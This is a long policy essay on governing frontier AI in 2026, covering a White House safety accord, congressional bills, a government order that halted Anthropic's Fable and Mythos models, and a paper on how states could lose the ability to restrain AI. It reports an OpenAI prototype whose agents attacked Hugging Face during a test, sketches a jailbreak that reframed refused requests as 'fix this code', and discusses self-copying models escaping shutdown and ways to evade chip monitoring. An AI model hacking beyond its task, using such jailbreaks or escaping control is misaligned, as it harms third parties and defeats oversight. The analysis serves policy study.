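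The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits the incident much better. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which later accounts list under its parent company, SpaceX) promised to monitor their models during training as well as deployment. They committed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

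If OpenAI had kept such a promise in July, it might have prevented the attack. An auditor who tried out the monitoring beforehand could have found that it did not warn the researchers running the test. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the Accord only morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and much of how it is tested.

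On 3 December the signatories accepted the Accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House wording quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters, 2026). None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every December deadline without anyone having audited a model.

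### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how the company designs its models.

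The FTC can act without a new law because it already has power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a false claim about safety. It can also demand documents that OpenAI left out of its public report. But its powers suit consumer fraud better than the July attack, whose main victim was another company. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it seeks an order, and large penalties follow if the company breaks it, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019. It also can't license a model or block a training run for being dangerous.

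### Bills before Congress

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Who would inspect | What the government could block | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties that increase with size | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | A system that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; sponsors are revising it |
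| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Evaluators, who would need no licence | A model, if the government shows a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Published by Politico in October; Anthropic promised changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems trained with over $100 million of compute, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | The government would receive incident reports | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
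| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development itself | Introduced in September |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies only | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, with evaluators embedded in each company | Release, internal use or training | An outline, not yet a bill |

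The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced two days after OpenAI's admission. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed up to then. According to the commentator amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the heaviest duties would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Amuse also writes that the verifiers would judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when staff use a model internally.

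California's law has no equivalent of that judgement. A competent verifier might have inspected OpenAI's test environments before July and insisted on better isolation, but it could also have missed the flaw. The government's emergency powers would probably not have helped, because a break-in at one company was not an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is close.

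The bill has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By late November, the bill's sponsors were revising it for a new House with a Democratic majority. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, thinks third-party audits are not enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

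Safety advocates judged Anthropic's leaked draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove its case in court before blocking a model. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary officials, but proof of imminent catastrophe may not exist until it is too late to act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

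The AI Kill Switch Act responded directly to the Hugging Face attack. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, defying an emergency order would cost more within eight days than the largest European fine, which would be $150 million. One violation of California's law would cost the same company 0.02% of its annual revenue.

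Yet the bill would not have stopped the attack, since OpenAI could already shut down its prototype. Nobody there knew that they needed to.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development. If it had been law in 2025, OpenAI would probably not have trained the prototype. The difficulty is deciding what to ban. In November, Reason argued that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise today's AI. That month, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement for the next Congress. This ban would be easier to explain, but it would still have to distinguish an AI that builds its successor from a programmer's tool.

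### Amodei's five principles and the waiting period

In 2025, Amodei supported only transparency laws, on the grounds that nobody yet knew exactly what form the dangers would take. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, went further. It compared frontier models to aircraft and called for outsiders to test them for risks involving hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block their deployment.

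In November Amodei set out five principles that reach inside the company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account:

- Companies would assess their safety measures whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
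- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help develop the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on compute, but he proposes no figures.

The first two principles would have applied to the July prototype from the day training began, so they pass the test better than any American law in force. Their effect would still depend on the quality of the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz supports them but doubts that they are strong enough to constrain companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a company could satisfy the letter of the law with a risk report that looks complete but reveals little. To prevent this, someone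 must have the power to reject inadequate reports.

The waiting period would have done nothing about the July attack, because the agents were taking a test and not building a successor. Its purpose is to stop AI research from accelerating faster than people can check the results. How much time it buys depends on how useful the new model is. If the wait lasts *W* days and the new model would make research *s* times as fast, the next generation arrives later by

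*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

provided that the work would take longer than the wait. As with Anthropic's six-week delay, researchers lose only the new model's extra help.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

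A waiting period slows AI development only a little while AI helps modestly, and most when AI does most of the work. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, which causes the same delay whether or not it is needed. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because an inspector would have to decide what counts as safety work, and staff could consult the forbidden model informally.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself. He optimistically assumes that AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits would total 360 to 540 days, though the actual delay would be about half that if each model doubles the speed of research. The law could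 delay development by months, but Häggström wants development to stop, so a wait that ends automatically would not satisfy him.

### How oversight weakens

AI inspectors have to understand the technology, and people who do can usually earn more by building it. The European Commission's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on funding research and promoting AI. Anthropic moved more engineers than that to security and reliability work in the summer of 2026. Licensing private verifiers would add inspectors, but the verifiers would recruit from the same small group of experts.

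The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's chosen model, shows the risk of a regulator delegating much of its work. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. By 2018 the company was certifying 96% of its own work, an agency official told The New York Times in 2019. Boeing had told the FAA that the software later involved in the two 737 MAX crashes could move the plane's tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. The Seattle Times found that the version on the finished planes could move it by 2.5 degrees, and that several FAA engineers had not known this.

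AI regulators depend on companies for information at least as heavily. California learns of an incident from the developer that caused it, so the state office receives no report if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Even the outside investigators of the July attack worked within limits that OpenAI set. A regulator could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to keep complete logs and by inspecting them without warning, but none of the American laws in force provides for routine surprise inspections.

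Companies also help to write the rules. In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the fines by 90% and replaced most of the text with language close to that of California's law. Under the Accord, the companies will meet to set the standards they apply to themselves.

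Industry support does not prove that a rule is weak. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and its staff have knowledge of frontier models that legislators need. The New York amendments are stronger evidence of industry influence than such support, because the earlier text is still available and anyone can see what was removed.

The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state laws without putting comparable federal rules in their place. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC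 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a White House framework sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard the following March, and in July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state laws.

None of these measures is a statute, but pressure from Washington may still have an effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason the state replaced the act, because its governor had already favoured a single national approach.

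Overriding state law is easier to defend when federal law offers something better. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California would lose some of its freedom to act, but the largest developers everywhere would be checked by licensed verifiers. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Amodei also wants federal legislation to leave stricter state laws in place, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the federal law. A floor protects the public if Congress passes a weak law or a regulator stops enforcing it, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

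New technology can also make a law's definitions obsolete. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI by its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on these models before finishing the law. The chapter's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is easy to calculate but measures only the compute used to train a model. As developers learn to get more from the same compute, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The Commission can adjust it, and California must review its own definitions every year from 2027.

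Trump added to the confusion over terms on the day he signed the Accord, when he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the order does not change the wording of statutes. A federal official may now use "super intelligence" for any chatbot, while Sanders's bill uses almost the same word for systems it would make illegal.

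### The case against strict rules

Rules meant to restrain AI companies can protect the large ones from competition, because a large developer can afford lawyers and months of delay, while a new one may run out of money. Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* (2025) made this argument against 50 different sets of state rules. The commentator amuse extends it to federal licensing, arguing that if only three firms qualify to inspect models and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage of inspectors has the same effect as a ban.

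The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection by requiring continuous verification only for companies that already spend billions, and by having a federal watchdog check each year whether there are enough verifiers. A start-up would escape the heaviest duties until it became very large. But if a small company could one day train a dangerous model cheaply, the exemptions that protect competition would also let that model avoid continuous verification.

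Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei estimates that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that slow approval will waste medicines discovered with AI. For such uses of AI, he worries more about too much regulation than too little. Many of the benefits opponents of regulation describe come from systems far below the frontier, such as software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. These bills mostly don't cover such systems. The harm from holding back a frontier model is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which discoveries it would have led to.

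Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of a "false baseline of safety". Companies that might have competed to be safer would, he argued, do only what the law required. This could happen where customers reward safety, but the argument is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, which customers can't judge, and for internal models, which have no customers.

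Standards written too early may also require the wrong precautions. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is usually voluntary and easier for experts to revise than a statute. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made such standards central to her October outline for AI regulation. But the company most willing to take risks can ignore voluntary guidance.

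In October 2025 Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed requiring only transparency from frontier developers, relying on the courts to compensate victims, and barring several kinds of state AI law for a three-year learning period. The attack on Hugging Face came nine months later. Supporters could answer that the attack did limited damage and taught legislators what to regulate, as a learning period is meant to do. But publishing a safety plan would not have isolated OpenAI's test environment, and courts can compensate victims only if both survive the harm. Congress could reduce the risk of locking in a bad standard by writing the goal into law and letting a regulator revise the tests and thresholds. The regulator would then have a great deal of discretion and would need enough experts to notice when a standard had stopped working.

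## Ordering AI to be stopped, and how long that will remain possible

A government can sometimes stop an AI system without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within five hours. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order is the clearest test so far of whether a state can stop an AI system, although the case was fairly easy.

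### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, has filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards.

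Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, believed they had found one. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

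The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, based on one source, that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive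 to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The jailbreak itself was probably minor. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report, described the jailbreak in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Fable refused to review some code for security problems but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

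Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic accepted three conditions. According to his letter, as reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), the company would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

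### Doubts about the order's legality and fairness

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Under that regulation, officials can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had already used similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

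Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on computers in a data centre. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that held that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the Commerce Department's apparent reading "a considerable stretch". It adds that the military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

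The government could reply that rivals can question a model many times and train their own model on its answers, so access may give away part of the technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the case was still pending when the government lifted the order a week later. An unlawful stop order could therefore have its full effect, good or bad, before a court rules on it.

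Critics also objected to how the government had reached its decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that officials did not publish the order or their reasons for it, or explain why they had singled out Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of pleading, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning. Both accounts could be true if the pleading took place on the day of the order.

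The government treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so without ever receiving an order, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Nobody had published a standard that either company could have tried to meet in advance.

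### What the order did not reach

The order shows that a state can halt a hosted product within hours. Customers use a hosted model over the internet, so whoever controls the servers can cut them all off at once. Officials did not have to seize computers or enter buildings. Anthropic disagreed with the order and had grounds to challenge it, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong reasons not to defy a letter that threatened prosecution.

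A dangerous model used inside a company would be harder to stop. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Fable and Mythos, or the company from training their successors. Rozenshtein noted that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials would also have to know that the internal model existed. They learned about Fable's jailbreak because Jassy happened to be on the phone, and in July OpenAI did not know for days that its unreleased prototype had attacked Hugging Face.

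Switching off Anthropic's servers would not stop someone from running a stolen copy of a model's weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce them by tracking goods with serial numbers. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s when it restricted exports of strong encryption. Supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

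American officials could not have recalled Kimi K2.7 either, because it is an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. So a ban on Fable alone left attackers with other ways to find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

No one resisted the June order, either. In a future case, a company might conceal a model or move it abroad, or an AI system that could copy itself might already be running elsewhere when the order arrived. Officials would then have to find and disconnect the right computers, and the June order gives no evidence of how well they could do that.

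### The restraint plan in "The Closing Window"

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Readers can accept his argument without agreeing that a halt is justified now, because it concerns only whether governments could still impose one if they came to believe that further development was too dangerous.

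How long states will be able to order a halt to AI depends on what they would have to do. Barnett assumes a plan in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors or devices on the chips check that nobody is using them for banned training. States also restrict research that would let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and they check that their rivals are doing the same. People could keep using existing AI systems that were not too dangerous.

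Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build a model that could. The term also covers any model that someone could modify to do either. So a system that is harmless in conversation but very good at AI research could qualify.

Slowing AI down or steering it towards safer methods would require many of the same capabilities as stopping it, since a state would still have to know who is training which systems. A system based mainly on legal liability or companies' own reports would depend less on these capabilities, but Barnett thinks it would also give less assurance.

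### Training a model and running it

The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to restrain than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few. To prevent dangerous training, a regulator can watch a limited number of very large sites, but once the model exists, the regulator has to watch every site that could run a copy.

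Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access could copy a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. A government that trusted the developer might accept its word, but a rival government probably would not.

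The June order may therefore make AI look easier to stop than it is. It stopped people from running a finished model, which is normally the harder task, but only because the known copies were on computers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled. If thousands of people had downloaded Mythos, the same letter would have achieved very little.

A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding against the pulses.

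### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and sorts them into four groups. The table also gives Barnett's judgement of how easily people could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Developers or states learn to deceive the devices that monitor chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
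| Limits on training | | Developers learn to train one model across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Training methods become more efficient; new kinds of AI, or longer running times, make training limits less useful |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights spread; a model able to survive on its own escapes or goes on release |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states, or the United States and China go to war | |

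Three of the four reversible developments are political, while all five that are almost impossible to reverse concern knowledge or models that already exist. A legislature can change its mind after an election, and a state that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method. Political will is therefore much less useful if it comes late, even if it is just as strong.

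The developments also make each other worse. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run from 100,000 to 1,000, a hidden stock of 1,000 chips would be enough for one. If AI systems can do AI research themselves, watching human researchers will not stop progress. Barnett's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some depend on circumstances. For example, states that refuse inspections might accept them within months of a shared scare, or not for decades.

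### Finding and tracking chips

Chips are the best physical chokepoint. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. Those factories rely on equally specialised suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. New manufacturing processes usually take decades to mature, so Barnett expects new chips to be easier to track than those already sold.

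Smugglers leave few records, and states may hide chips in military data centres. A government that expects a worldwide ban might stockpile chips so that it could continue developing AI in secret. Even if most chips are in large, known sites, many could be elsewhere. As an illustration, if 95% of 20 million chips were in monitored data centres, the other million would be enough for ten runs of 100,000 chips each, provided someone could bring them together. This is why Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips and not just their share.

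Barnett wants governments to find existing chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location. New chips would work only while they could prove their location, so owners could not keep using them after turning off the tracker. Small customers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Governments would also limit exports of chipmaking machinery to keep production in few places.

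Developers could get around a limit on large sites by splitting a training run among many small ones. Frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to do this efficiently. Regulators could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored groups of chips or limiting their memory. They could also ask internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic that such training produces. Each response would bring more people under surveillance, and a skilled developer might still disguise the traffic.

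### Falling training requirements

Even perfect tracking becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a run needs *N*<sub>0</sub> chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a run of the same length on the same kind of chip needs

*N*<sub>0</sub> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> chips.

Barnett cites estimates of *r* ranging from 3 to 60. For a run that needs 100,000 chips today, they imply very different futures:

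| Yearly fall in the requirement | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 years |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Less than 1 | 2.8 years |

After four years at the slowest rate, threefold a year, inspectors would be looking for 1,200 chips, which use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes. At the tenfold rate, they would be looking for ten, which would fit in a cupboard. A legal threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering the same models. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁴ after four years at the threefold rate, or 10²² at the tenfold rate. Better chips would shorten these times.

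The calculation is about matching today's frontier models, which may not be dangerous enough to need a ban. It assumes that progress continues at a steady rate. The last column should not be taken literally, because a single chip may not have enough memory for the job. But the range of estimates is so wide that a government can't know whether it has three years or ten.

Governments could slow the fall in the number of chips needed by restricting research. Barnett thinks they would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. If the number fell threefold each year instead of tenfold, the run would need 1,200 chips after four years instead of 10. To enforce the restrictions, governments could keep a register of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier at present, so a secret government project might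 have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and the restrictions would conflict with scientists' ordinary freedom to publish.

### Whether anyone could recognise a point of no return

Barnett concedes that the developments have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. People may learn only afterwards that they have passed a limit. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

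A sceptic can fairly object that a warning without a date could justify restrictions at any time, and that no evidence could disprove it. Barnett replies in part that the trends are visible even if the limits are not. For example, the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Governments can measure some of these trends and decide in advance how to respond at particular levels. That would not reveal the true limit, but it would let people criticise the policy in light of new measurements.

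Restraining AI also gets harder in stages, rather than becoming impossible at a single point. Governments would first have to watch large data centres, then small ones, and eventually search for individual copies of a model. A government that misses the first stage may still be able to act at the second, but with much more harm to the economy and to privacy.

Companies may already have passed one limit by training models that are dangerous by Barnett's broad definition. METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, and Larsen and colleagues thought today's pretrained models might need only further training to become superhuman researchers. If they are right, governments have lost their easiest option, which was to prevent the training of such models, and nobody can prove that the developers have deleted every copy. Governments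 could still monitor the few companies that hold the weights, which would be far easier than containing a public release.

### The danger of a power to stop AI

A government that can shut down dangerous AI can also shut down AI it merely finds inconvenient, or threaten to do so to make a company obey. Anthropic had faced similar pressure before the June order. After it refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing even non-military business with it.

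*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, called the government's evidence for the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "slim". The judge found the measures illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), though a separate case was still pending in another court. The ruling shows that courts can check abuse. It came in August, about six months after the measures, though the judge had temporarily blocked some of them earlier.

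The June order had a better legal basis and a more plausible security reason, but the earlier dispute made it hard to trust. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. If officials can halt a company's main product with a private letter, the company will find it harder to refuse them anything else. A badly designed power to stop AI could therefore weaken another safeguard, a developer's ability to refuse dangerous uses of its models.

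Such a power could also help some developers at the expense of others. Stopping one leading company lets its rivals pull ahead, while stopping all the leaders gives smaller developers a chance to catch up. The state might benefit most. If companies had to stop while military laboratories carried on in secret, the people who command armies would control the most capable systems.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an essay that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies and that one more ban would add little to state power. It notes that treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did not lead to totalitarianism. Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties that forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence. In principle, this addresses the fear of a state monopoly,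 but it depends on inspectors getting into rival powers' most secret sites.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Ordinary people never needed enriched uranium for their work, but hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. A government that controls the data centres could pressure any business that relies on them, whereas chemical weapons give a state no similar power over its own economy.

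The essay's stronger argument is that enforcing a ban would require less intrusive monitoring if governments acted early. As long as a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips, governments can enforce a ban by watching large data centres, and most people would never meet an inspector. If better chips and methods make dangerous development possible on a laptop, enforcement would mean monitoring homes and offices. This gives people who fear state power a reason to favour acting early, but only if they think a ban may eventually be necessary. If they think it never will be, they will see each new monitoring system only as a risk to liberty.

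Few of those involved in the June dispute argued that governments should have no power to order an AI stopped. Mowshowitz thought the evidence against Fable was worthless, but he still wanted the White House to be able to demand a takedown and, in an emergency, to receive some deference before others examined its claims. He also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want a statute to set out how the government may use this power.

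An emergency order could, for example, expire after two weeks unless a court and independent technical experts confirmed it. The June order would have needed confirmation by 26 June, and the government would have had to defend Amazon's report to experts who understood it. Secret evidence might still make the review difficult, and two weeks is long enough to harm a company. But the limit would preserve the speed that made the June order effective while making emergency orders harder to use as punishment.

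### The cost of preparing early

A government that orders AI to be stopped can damage its own country's AI industry. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the value of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on customers around the world adopting their best models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that lasting restrictions would be bad news for American technology companies. Customers abroad learned in June that Washington could cut them off without notice. Critics also feared that the export ban would drive foreign researchers away, since it treated them as security risks.

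Preparing to use the power should cost much less. Barnett calls the costs relatively small but gives no figures, and stresses that the paper's immediate proposals would not halt anything. Governments would track chips, keep their production in few places, pay for research on monitoring devices, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks with rival states.

Requiring small customers to rent AI chips instead of buying them would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large cloud companies, some of which also develop frontier models. Location trackers built into chips could reveal commercial secrets, and hackers might find a way to disable those chips. No monitoring device yet exists that could withstand an attack by a state, so a government that mandates such devices too soon could pay for a system that a determined rival would defeat.

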